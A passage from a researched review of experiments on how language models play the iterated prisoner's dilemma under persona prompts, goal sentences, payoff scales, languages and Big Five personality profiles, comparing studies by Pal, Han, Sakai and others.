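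Pal and colleagues asked each model for its move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, fifty times per situation. The share of L answers estimates the probability of cooperating in that situation, and the five probabilities make up a memory-one strategy. For instance, Gemini chose L 21 times after mutual defection, so its estimated probability there is 0.42. The table gives the counts out of fifty for the prompt with no added sentence. In CC, CD, DC and DD, the model's own last move comes first.

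| Model | First round | CC | CD | DC | DD | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | roughly win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | roughly Forgiver |
| Llama | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | roughly generous tit-for-tat |

Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat that sometimes cooperates after a defection. The approximate names are loose, so the counts are a better guide. For example, Pal and colleagues call Gemini's rule win-stay, lose-shift here but grim trigger in another experiment, although Gemini cooperated 21 times out of 50 after mutual defection in both.

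All five models kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, and four always retaliated when exploited. They differed mainly in what they did after defecting themselves. After exploiting a partner, for example, Claude always went back to cooperating and GPT-4o never did. But these models seldom defect against each other. When Pal and colleagues had them play each other for "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round of all fifteen games, so those games did not show these differences.

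### Nine added sentences

Four of the nine sentences were meant to make the models more competitive, four to make them more cooperative, and one, "Play like a pro", to be neutral. The table gives the closest rule under each sentence, and ≈ marks an approximate match.

The last column, calculated from the published counts, measures how much the models differ. It gives the average difference between two models' probabilities of cooperating, taken over all ten pairs of models and all five situations. The average is 0 if all five models play the same rule and can be at most 0.6. If one model does the opposite of the other four in one situation and all five agree in the rest, it is 0.08.

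| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forgiver | ≈ win-stay, lose-shift | grim trigger | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ generous tit-for-tat | 0.257 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | always defect | always defect | always defect | ≈ always defect | ≈ grim trigger | 0.163 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | always defect | always defect | always defect | ≈ always defect | ≈ always defect | 0.023 |
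| "Maximize your own number of points" | always defect | ≈ always defect | ≈ always defect | ≈ win-stay, lose-shift | grim trigger | 0.317 |
| "Think about winning" | always defect | ≈ always defect | always defect | ≈ grim trigger | grim trigger | 0.282 |
| "Play like a pro" | ≈ win-stay, lose-shift | ≈ grim trigger | ≈ grim trigger | ≈ win-stay, lose-shift | grim trigger | 0.164 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver | 0.114 |
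| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Forgiver | ≈ always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver | 0.099 |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | ≈ always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver | 0.081 |
| "Be a saint" | always cooperate | always cooperate | always cooperate | always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | 0.082 |

The five models do converge under "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", since their rules become nearly identical. The only remaining cooperation was in the first round, 7 times for GPT-5 and 11 times for Llama. But this convergence mostly shows that all five models follow instructions.

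The request to get more points than the other agent is a little less direct. Always defecting is a sound response, since a player who never cooperates can't finish behind. Four models always defected, but Llama played grim trigger, which can be exploited once and finish behind.

The four cooperative sentences brought the models together in every situation except one. Under all four, every model always opened with cooperation, always continued it and always returned to it after mutual defection. After exploiting a partner they nearly always cooperated too, with Llama's 41 out of fifty the lowest count. What still divided them was how often, out of fifty times, they cooperated after being exploited:

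| Model | No added sentence | Do not exploit | Other's welfare | Fair outcomes | Saint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini | 0 | 2 | 40 | 48 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 50 | 26 | 3 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Llama | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sentences about fairness and sainthood give almost the same mean difference, but Gemini is the exception for fairness and Llama is the exception for sainthood. Claude always tolerated exploitation under "do not exploit" and never under "fair outcomes", while Gemini did nearly the reverse. The same goal can therefore make one model lenient and leave another as strict as before.

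Llama became stricter under every cooperative sentence. With no added sentence, it was the only model that sometimes cooperated after being exploited. Under "Be a saint" it never did, while the other four did at least sometimes. Because Llama and the other four moved in opposite directions, this interaction between model and persona does not depend on the scale of measurement.

Overall, all five models responded strongly and in the expected direction, whereas one-word labels sometimes had the opposite effect in the experiments by Han and colleagues. If all 250 answers under each sentence count equally, the persona effect ("Be a saint" minus "Exploit the other agent as much as possible") is 100 percentage points for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, 97 for GPT-5 and 75 for Llama.

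### Why "Maximize your own number of points" divides the models

This sentence adds little to the prompt, which already says that the final reward is the total number of points over all rounds. It still changed three models from cooperators into defectors:

| Model | First round | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
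| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 16 | 38 |
| Llama | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini and GPT-4o sometimes cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they would never reach that outcome in a game played by these rules, because they open with defection and defect after every other outcome.

The mean difference between models rises only from 0.257 to 0.317 because two larger shifts partly cancel. In the first round and after mutual cooperation, the average difference rises from 0.04 to 0.58. In the three situations after a defection by either player, it falls from 0.40 to 0.14. The sentence made the models respond more similarly to defection but divided them over whether to start or continue cooperating. "Think about winning" produced nearly the same division.

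Defecting was also a poor way to maximise points. Pal and colleagues calculated how many points per round each model's rule would earn against each of the five rules, including its own, in a game with a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round. With no added sentence, each model's five scores totalled between 14.6 and 15.0 points. With "Maximize your own number of points" added, the totals fell to 6.8 for each of the three defectors, 7.7 for GPT-5 and 9.0 for Llama.

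GPT-5 did well mainly because it cooperated with its own copy. Without the games against copies, it would have come last. It returned to cooperation so often after mutual defection that opponents that always defected could exploit it repeatedly, earning 2.74 points a round to its 0.56. Llama played grim trigger, so a defector could exploit it only once.

These results are a reason to be cautious about prompts that seem neutral. The standard prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* includes the instruction "maximize your total points over all rounds". The words "over all rounds" may encourage models to think beyond the current round, but the instruction closely resembles one that made three of these five models defect.

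### Partners and rivals

Game theorists also sort these rules into partners and rivals. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) describes these two classes, which contain most of the well-known strategies. A player using a partner strategy aims to share the payoff for mutual cooperation and punishes an opponent who tries to get more. Formally, a partner strategy is a Nash equilibrium and always cooperates with a copy of itself. A player using a rival strategy never earns less than any opponent. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) called rival strategies competitive.

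A partner is never the first to defect, and a rival is never the first to cooperate. No strategy can therefore be both in a game with a finite expected length. If the game goes on forever and later rounds count as much as early ones, a single loss does not change the average payoff. Grim trigger can then be both, because an opponent can exploit it only once. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) showed by exhaustive enumeration that other strategies also combine the two roles.

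When the prompt has no added sentence, Pal and colleagues classify all five models' rules for the infinite game as partners, and GPT-4o's rule, grim trigger, as a rival too. When the prompt adds "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five rules are only rivals. With "Maximize your own number of points", the rules from Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o are only rivals, GPT-5's is only a partner, and Llama's is both.

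All four cooperative sentences also reduce the number of partners, but for a different reason. Three of the five rules are partners when the prompt mentions the other agent's welfare, two when it mentions fair outcomes, one under "Be a saint" and none under "do not exploit". A player who always cooperates is neither a partner nor a rival, because a constant defector earns 5 points a round against it. Llama remains a partner under "Be a saint" because it still retaliates.

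A model can lose the label by being only a little lenient. Suppose it opens with cooperation and keeps cooperating while its partner does, but cooperates with probability *q* after being exploited and *s* after mutual defection. Against a constant defector, the long-run share *x* of rounds in which the model cooperates satisfies *x* = *qx* + *s*(1 − *x*), so *x* = *s*/(1 − *q* + *s*). The defector earns 1 + 4*x* points a round, which exceeds the 3 points from steady cooperation if *q* + *s* is greater than 1.

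For Forgiver, *s* is 1, so any positive *q* disqualifies it as a partner. GPT-5 lost the partner label under "Think about fair outcomes" because it cooperated one time in fifty after being exploited, which would let a constant defector earn about 3.02 points a round instead of 3. Llama's rule with no added sentence cooperates after exploitation much more often (*q* = 0.26) but stays within the limit because *s* is only 0.56.

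The labels therefore describe the estimated rule more than the model. Claude never cooperated after being exploited in fifty attempts, but the confidence interval that Pal and colleagues give for a count of zero extends to 7 per cent, and Claude would lose the label at any value above zero. Even if we take the counts at face value, only GPT-4o and Llama remain partners in the condition with no added sentence when the game has a 1 per cent chance of stopping.

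### Stopping probability and payoffs

A higher chance of stopping gives players less reason to cooperate, so Pal and colleagues also told the models that the game would end after each round with probability 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent. Claude played Forgiver every time, even when the game would last only two rounds on average. After exploiting a partner, GPT-5 cooperated 43 times out of 50 when the chance of stopping was 1 per cent, but only 9 times out of 50 when it was 50 per cent.

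The supplement contains two sets of counts for this experiment, which differ for Gemini and GPT-4o. In both sets, Gemini opened with cooperation less often as the chance of stopping rose, from 49 times at 1 per cent to 10 in one set and 23 in the other at 50 per cent. GPT-4o always opened with cooperation, but the number of times it cooperated after mutual defection at 1 per cent is 17 in one set and 41 in the other.

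Llama almost always played grim trigger at all four probabilities. This was a large change from the generous rule it used when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", so its consistency across the probabilities may not mean it was indifferent to the length of the game. Llama also switched to grim trigger under "Play like a pro", "Think about winning" and "Maximize your own number of points". These lines have little in common, so the switch is weak evidence that Llama responded to any particular goal.

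In another experiment, Pal and colleagues raised *x*, the number of points each player earned for mutual defection, from 0 to 10. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 10 + *x*, and the cooperator got nothing. Defecting therefore always earned a player *x* points more than cooperating. Claude played Forgiver until *x* reached 10, where mutual defection earns as much as mutual cooperation, and then switched to tit-for-tat. Gemini cooperated in the first round 50 times at *x* = 0 but only 5 times at *x* = 9. GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation up to *x* = 9, but as *x* rose it became less likely to return to cooperation after mutual defection.

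Small changes in *x* sometimes had large effects. Raising *x* from 1 to 2 cut GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection from 47 times to 5. After being exploited, Llama cooperated 13 times at *x* = 2, 30 times at *x* = 3 and 5 times at *x* = 5, with no clear trend.

Pal and colleagues also entered the rules from fifteen of these experiments, none of which had a competitive or cooperative sentence, in round-robin tournaments. They report that Claude won twelve and finished in the top three in all of them, and they credit Forgiver for this. But the rankings in their supplement show Claude first or joint first in only seven tournaments, and last in two. Many of the margins are negligible because most pairs settle into mutual cooperation. For example, in the tournament with no added sentence, GPT-5 beat Claude by 14.9793 points to 14.9792.

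### Longer histories and a known last round

The rules change when a model is shown more than one earlier round. Pal and colleagues repeated the questions with the last two outcomes, for a total of 21 situations including the first two rounds. After exploiting its partner, Claude then returned to cooperation only if its defection had been retaliation for being exploited in the round before. Against a constant defector, it would now cooperate in four of ten rounds, compared with Forgiver's five.

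After being exploited, GPT-5 cooperated 46 times out of 50 if it had exploited its partner in the round before, as if accepting the retaliation. Otherwise it almost never cooperated. Llama cooperated 38 times after a single exploitation that followed mutual cooperation, but never after being exploited twice in a row.

In the ten-round games, each model played one game against every model, including a copy of itself, and saw the full history. When the prompt said that the game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all its games, so it took the last-round gain but did not apply the same reasoning to earlier rounds. The other four models cooperated in every round.

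At least two of those four models can recognise a single-round dilemma. When the prompt described one round with no further interaction, Claude and GPT-4o defected in all 50 answers. Gemini defected in 42 and Llama in none. Claude and GPT-4o evidently did not treat the last of ten rounds as a single-round game, perhaps because it followed nine rounds of mutual cooperation.

### How much weight the counts can bear

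Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' output nearly deterministic, so 50 answers from one model are close to a single answer repeated, unlike answers from 50 people. Their confidence intervals describe only how stable a model's answer is to one exact prompt. Each goal had only one wording, so a model's response to "Think about fair outcomes" may not represent how it responds to fairness goals in general.

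Every request also included the system prompt "Follow specified goals", which may have made the added sentences influence the models more than they would in ordinary use. The same prompt was used in the condition with no added sentence, where the only thing resembling a goal was the total number of points.

L was always the cooperative option and always came first in the prompt, so a model that tends to choose L, or whichever option is listed first, would look cooperative. Such a tendency might partly explain why Llama cooperated in all fifty single-round answers, although it chose R often enough elsewhere to rule out a simple habit of choosing L.

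The five models are also no longer current. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study of how models treat one another, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The way models play has changed so much between versions that the counts for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are a poor guide to how these successors would respond to the same nine sentences.

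## Cooperative and selfish labels in round-by-round play

Language models differ in how they respond to the prompts "You are cooperative" and "You are selfish", and some cooperate more when told they are selfish. Han and colleagues gave these labels to Qwen3 235B, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Qwen cooperated in 7 per cent of its decisions under the cooperative label and in 80 per cent under the selfish one. Claude and Gemini followed the labels when payoffs were of ordinary size but did the reverse when payoffs were very small.

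### The game

Each model played copies of itself in software that Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues introduced in *FAIRGAME* (2025). The prompt told each agent that it and its opponent had been arrested and were in separate cells. In every round, each agent chose Option A or Option B and received a penalty, which it was supposed to minimize. If both chose B, each got a penalty of 2, and if both chose A, each got 6. If they chose differently, the one who chose A got 0 and the other got 10, so A is defection and B is cooperation.

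The agents knew there would be ten rounds and saw all earlier moves, but not their opponent's label. Han and colleagues used every combination of labels, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They also multiplied the four penalties by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. Each model played 2,000 games, which gave 200,000 decisions across all models.

### Payoffs that should not matter

Multiplying all the penalties by the same positive number does not change the players' incentives. Defecting lowers a player's penalty by 2 against a cooperator and by 4 against a defector. At a scale of 0.01 these reductions are 0.02 and 0.04, so defection still dominates, and both players still do better when both cooperate than when both defect. In an open-ended game against grim trigger, where *p* is the chance of another round, always cooperating gives an expected total penalty of 2/(1 − *p*)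 and always defecting gives 6*p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good when *p* is one third or more, and this threshold is the same at any scale because the multiplier cancels out.

Cooperation still varied with the scale in all five models. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates in per cent, averaged over labels and languages, and the scale at which each occurred. Han and colleagues calculated the ranges before rounding.

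| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 (at 0.25) | 45.2 (at 1) | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 (at 0.01) | 68.0 (at 5) | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 (at 1,000) | 87.2 (at 0.25) | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9 (at 100) | 49.4 (at 0.1) | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 (at 0.01) | 91.0 (at 2) | 63.6 |

Higher stakes alone do not explain these differences. Grok cooperated 88 per cent of the time at a scale of 10, 65 per cent at 100 and 87 per cent at 1,000. The five models' changes partly cancel out, so their average varies by only 15 points. Most of the models responded to the scale in the first round, when they had no history to react to, and Grok's first-round cooperation varied by 76 points. In experiments with people, by contrast, raising real stakes usually has modest effects, which appear mainly when the sums are large relative to income.

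Payoff size matters in theories where players in a finite population copy one another and are more likely to copy a better-scoring player when the difference in scores is larger. Larger payoffs then mean stronger selection. When Han and colleagues solved such a model numerically, the long-run share of always defect rose from 27 per cent at the smallest payoff scale to almost 100 per cent at a scale of 100. By contrast, the share of the language models' games that most resembled always defect fell on average from 44 per cent at the smallest scale to 28 per cent at the largest, mainly because of GPT and Grok.

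The prompt's language also affected the models differently. Averaged over the ten scales, switching from English to Vietnamese lowered GPT's cooperation rate from about 80 to 57 per cent and Claude's from about 41 to 24. It raised Grok's rate from about 74 to 84 per cent and left Qwen's unchanged. Comparisons with Arabic and Chinese are less reliable because those two prompts mistakenly combine a description of penalties with an instruction to maximise reward.

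### Persona effects in both directions

Han and colleagues report each model's average cooperation rate and its persona effect. Half of the agents were labelled cooperative and half selfish, so the rate under the cooperative label is the average plus half the effect, and the rate under the selfish label is the average minus half the effect. The table gives the results as percentages and separates the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeds 1, from the other eight.

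| Model | Cooperative, 0.01–0.1 | Selfish, 0.01–0.1 | Effect | Cooperative, 0.25–1,000 | Selfish, 0.25–1,000 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.2 | 50.4 | −22.2 | 52.4 | 31.7 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.2 | 55.7 | −13.5 | 64.5 | 62.7 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 51.5 | 97.1 | −45.6 | 86.5 | 64.1 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.0 | 94.1 | −91.1 | 8.3 | 76.2 | −67.9 |
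| Grok 4.20 | 13.7 | 57.8 | −44.1 | 65.0 | 95.3 | −30.3 |
| *Range* | 48.5 | 46.7 | | 78.2 | 63.6 | |
| *Standard deviation* | 19.9 | 22.6 | | 29.0 | 23.2 | |

At the eight larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative label, GPT cooperated almost equally under both, and Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish label. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more under the selfish label. The change was abrupt, with Gemini's persona effect going from −58 points at a scale of 0.1 to +12 at 0.25.

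Models given the same label still cooperated at very different rates. At the larger scales, the gap between the most and least cooperative models was 78 points under the cooperative label and 64 under the selfish one. Gemini cooperated most and Qwen least under the cooperative label, whereas Grok cooperated most and Claude least under the selfish one. Across the five models, cooperation rates under the two labels were practically uncorrelated.

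Without a neutral condition, it is harder to tell whether the labels pushed the models further apart. The nearest substitute is each model's average over both labels. At the larger scales these averages span 38 points, much less than the range under either label. If the models would play near those averages without a label, then both labels drive them apart, but a model with no label might play quite differently.

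The reversed models do not account for all of the spread. Swapping Qwen's and Grok's rates between the two labels, as if each model had simply reversed the labels' meanings, would still leave a range of 43 points under the cooperative label and 57 under the selfish one.

A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed the labels at every scale. Han and colleagues report it in an appendix because Google offered it only as a preview, so others may be unable to repeat the test. At the larger scales, it cooperated about 95 per cent of the time under the cooperative label and 27 per cent under the selfish one. At the two smallest scales, the labels had opposite effects on two models from the same Google product line, with a persona effect of +58 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and −46 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

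### Why "cooperative" might lead to defection

Han and colleagues suggest that the arrest story makes the word "cooperative" ambiguous, because a suspect can cooperate with a partner by staying silent or with the police by confessing. They call this the most likely explanation for Qwen's and Grok's behavior, but they did not test it and so make no claim about the cause.

The size of Qwen's effect fits this explanation. Qwen responded strongly to its label, but in the wrong direction, whereas a model that ignored the label would show an effect near zero. But the prompt leaves a lot for the model to fill in. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) includes an English version from the same software. It mentions an arrest and separate cells but no interrogator, confession or silence, so a model would have to add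 the police from its knowledge of the familiar story.

Results from older models are mixed. In February 2025, Buscemi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B with the same arrest story and the same two labels. The labels mostly worked as intended. Selfish agents exploited cooperative ones, and pairs of selfish agents got high penalties. The story therefore does not by itself reverse the meaning of "cooperative". When agents were given famous characters instead of labels, one playing Adolf Hitler consistently betrayed and one playing Mahatma Gandhi consistently cooperated.

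But Proverbio and colleagues found that pairs of selfish Mistral agents got lower penalties than pairs of cooperative ones. Lower penalties mean more cooperation, since a pair's penalties add up to 4 when both cooperate, 10 when one does and 12 when neither does. Pairs of cooperative Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had the lowest penalties in English and the highest in the other four languages. *More at Stake* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), an earlier experiment by Han's group, reports that cooperative pairs of models such as Mistral Large defected most in Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese.

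Mistral's reversal disappeared in a different game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used the same labels in a three-player game with no arrest story, where each player could pay 10 units into a shared pool or keep them. Cooperative agents contributed more than selfish ones. Selfish agents contributed about 2 per cent of the time with Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1 per cent with Mistral Large and never with GPT-4o. Rates this close to zero leave little room for differences between the models.

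This contrast fits the police explanation but does not prove it, because the shared-pool game also replaced penalties with rewards and made explicit which choice helped the group. Pal and colleagues also dropped the story and used points. "Be a saint" and "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" then had the expected effects in all five of their models, none of which was Qwen or Grok.

A model might also misread the penalties as points to collect. Option B would then earn 10 against A and 2 against B, while Option A would earn 6 and 0. B would earn more whatever the other player did, but two players would get 6 each if both chose A and 2 each if both chose B. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options swapped. A selfish agent would choose B and a cooperative one A, as Qwen tends to do. Something similar may have happened in a 2025 study by Huynh and colleagues, who suspected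 Claude 3.5 Haiku of maximising its penalties in Vietnamese at a scale of 0.1.

Grok's results by language suggest the same kind of confusion, at least at some scales. At a scale of 10, Grok cooperated in practically every round in English, French and Vietnamese, whichever label it had. Its persona effect of −21 points at that scale must therefore come almost entirely from Arabic and Chinese, the two languages whose prompts wrongly ask the model to maximise a reward. The same is true at a scale of 1,000.

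The faulty prompts cannot fully explain these effects. At a scale of 100, Grok's effect is too large to come from Arabic and Chinese alone. At a scale of 0.01, Qwen could show an effect of −90 points only if it strongly reversed the labels in all five languages. Even with a correct prompt, Qwen might have misread the penalties or interpreted cooperation as cooperating with the police.

Neither explanation accounts for the sudden change in Claude and Gemini between scales of 0.1 and 0.25, since the story and the labels stayed the same. Han and colleagues suggest that the fixed text may influence the models more when the numbers are small, and that models may represent fractions differently from whole numbers. In a small check with Gemini, however, writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed overall cooperation by only about one point.

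Han and colleagues propose removing the story while keeping the penalties. If Qwen then followed its labels, the story would be the cause of the reversal. If the reversal remained, the next step would be to keep the story and replace the penalties with points, to test whether Qwen was misreading the penalties. The Arabic and Chinese prompts would need correcting first. If neither change restored the intended effect, the cause might be how the labs train their models to follow instructions. Han and colleagues suggest testing that by comparing an open model before and after this training.

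### Named strategies and retaliation

Most of the agents' ten-round records matched none of the four strategies that Han and colleagues looked for: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. At the eight larger scales, 54 per cent of Qwen's records matched exactly one strategy, as did 17 per cent of Grok's, 16 per cent of Gemini's, 8 per cent of GPT's and 4 per cent of Claude's. Some of the other records matched several.

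Claude and GPT departed from the nearest rule in about two of every ten rounds. A player tossing a coin every round would depart in about three, so the four rules describe these two models poorly. Han and colleagues also trained a classifier to label every record with the rule it most resembled, but about 95 per cent of the records labelled tit-for-tat, and 97 per cent of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift, did not fit any of the four rules exactly. Those labels are therefore weak evidence that a model reciprocates.

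Qwen and Grok made the same move in all ten rounds in about 60 per cent of their games, while Claude did so in 9 per cent. Together with Qwen's average rates, this suggests that the label mostly determines which move Qwen repeats.

Han and colleagues also measured how the previous round affects a model's next move. In the table, "Partner's move" is how much more often a model cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. "Own move" is the same difference for the model's own previous move. The last column, calculated from their estimates, shows how much a model's cooperation changes after it is exploited, compared with after mutual cooperation. All figures are in percentage points, and the last two rows show two exact strategies for comparison.

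| Player | Partner's move | Own move | Effect of being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +24.3 | +28.8 | −41.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +14.1 | +27.7 | −19.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +16.9 | +57.3 | −18.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | −9.5 | +74.9 | +18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | +18.9 | +69.0 | −19.6 |
| *Tit-for-tat* | +100 | 0 | −100 |
| *Grim trigger* | +50 | +50 | −100 |

All five models followed their own last move more than their partner's, though in Claude the difference was small. Part of this difference comes from combining agents with different labels, because an agent's last move is a clue to its label, and the label affects its next move. A player with no memory that cooperated at Qwen's average rates, 7 per cent under one label and 80 per cent under the other, would still score about 54 points in the "Own move" column. Much of Qwen's apparent tendency to repeat its last move may therefore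 come from its label.

The last column is a more direct measure of retaliation. Being exploited made Claude much less likely to cooperate in the next round, but it lowered cooperation by only about 20 points in GPT, Gemini and Grok. Qwen cooperated more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. On average, a player who defected against these agents would have faced much weaker retaliation than from tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

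Claude Haiku 4.5 is the one model here that Affonso also tested without a persona. Its overall cooperation rate was similar in the two studies, at 39.8 per cent in Affonso's and 41.5 per cent in this one. But its partner's last move changed its cooperation rate by 63 percentage points in Affonso's games and by only 24 here. The story, languages and opponents also differed, so the labels may not have caused the weaker reciprocity.

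## Personality traits and characters as personas

When a persona prompt describes a whole personality, agreeableness affects cooperation far more than any other trait. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both defected in every round when given the lowest agreeableness score. Both cooperated more with the highest score, but defectors exploited GPT-4o more often than GPT-5. Most of these experiments cover models from a single lab, so they are better evidence of differences between versions than between labs.

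The Big Five scores people on openness (curiosity), conscientiousness (reliability), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (trust and concern for others) and neuroticism (anxiety). The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator sorts people into sixteen types using four either-or choices: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving.

### Giving a model its own profile back

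In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) measured each model's self-reported personality before assigning it one. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 rate the 44 statements of a standard questionnaire from 1 to 5. The table shows each model's average over twenty runs, alongside human averages from an earlier survey.

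| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. They played 100 games against each, first with only the rules in the prompt and then with their own five scores added.

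Adding the scores made all three models cooperate more, so the scores worked as an instruction rather than only describing how each model already played. The three profiles are so similar that the models received nearly the same persona, that of a calm, conscientious and agreeable player.

The models responded to it differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated significantly more with the constant defector and the random player, but not with the other three opponents. In an earlier version of the paper, based on ten games per opponent, Sakai and colleagues report that GPT-4o also cooperated more with these two, especially the random player. GPT-5's cooperation hardly changed with the constant defector and increased only slightly with the random player.

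GPT-5's behaviour changed mainly towards the three cooperative opponents. When given only the rules, it often cooperated until the last round and then defected, as it did in the games run by Pal and colleagues. When its profile was added, its cooperation with these opponents rose to nearly 100 per cent and its payoffs fell, as we would expect if the profile stopped it from defecting at the end. Against tit-for-tat, a player earns 32 points by defecting only in round 10 and 30 by never defecting. The profile thus seems to have removed one difference between GPT-5 and the two older models, but not the difference in how they treated defectors.

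The opponent still affected cooperation much more than the profile did. Based on a calculation from the published test statistics, the opponent accounts for about 11 times as much of the variation in cooperation as the profile in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29 times as much in GPT-4o and 38 times as much in GPT-5.

### Very high and very low scores

Sakai and colleagues next set one trait score at a time to 1 or 5 and left the other four at their measured values. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with a partner that always did, and GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated least at this setting. Changing the other traits had little effect, although low extraversion slightly reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's cooperation with the constant defector and the random player. By contrast, the label "You are selfish" made some models cooperate more in Han and colleagues' experiments.

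Raising agreeableness to 5 had a weaker effect than lowering it to 1, but it was also a smaller change. The starting score was 4.27, so raising it added only 0.73 points, while lowering it removed 3.27. The size of the change does not explain why the other traits mattered so little, since openness fell by more than 3.5 points without much effect.

A likelier reason is that agreeableness partly means cooperativeness, as Sakai and colleagues define it. An agreeableness score of 1 is then close to an instruction to defect. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did converge at that score, but this is weak evidence, for the same reason as with "Exploit the other agent as much as possible".

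High agreeableness exposed the models to exploitation. GPT-4o cooperated most with the constant defector and the random player when its agreeableness score was 5, and it earned less on average than at any other setting. GPT-5's cooperation with these two opponents rose less, so it lost less. The two models had treated these opponents broadly similarly when given only the rules, so the difference comes from how they responded to the persona. Models also differed in this respect when Pal and colleagues tested cooperative goal sentences.

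Sakai and colleagues conclude that newer models can adopt a cooperative personality while still guarding against defectors, and they suggest that strategic reasoning explains this. The experiment does not test that explanation, since they ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. They also compared only three models, which differ in many other ways, and that is too few to establish a trend across generations.

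### Does a reported personality predict play?

The questionnaire could not have predicted these differences, because the three models reported almost identical agreeableness. *Predictive Validity of LLM Personality Reports*, by Huang and Hadfi, tested more directly whether reported personality predicts behaviour. They used adjectives to give agents different Big Five personalities. Each agent then rated itself on 50 statements (the self-report), and other agents talked with it and rated it on the same statements (the observer report). Pairs of agents then played five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for ten rounds each.

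Self-reported and observer-rated traits both predicted play only weakly. Observer-rated agreeableness was the best predictor of cooperation and forgiveness, but it explained 8.7 per cent of the variation between agents in cooperation and 9.7 per cent in forgiveness. Extraversion was the best self-reported predictor of cooperation and explained 4.8 per cent. These figures pool the prisoner's dilemma with two easier games in which the players' interests largely agree, so they may not apply to the prisoner's dilemma alone.

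An agent's description of itself is therefore a poor substitute for observing how it plays. Agreeableness can have a large effect when researchers set it to an extreme, as Sakai and colleagues did, but still predict little about behavior when agents' scores differ by ordinary amounts.

### Roles for GPT-3.5

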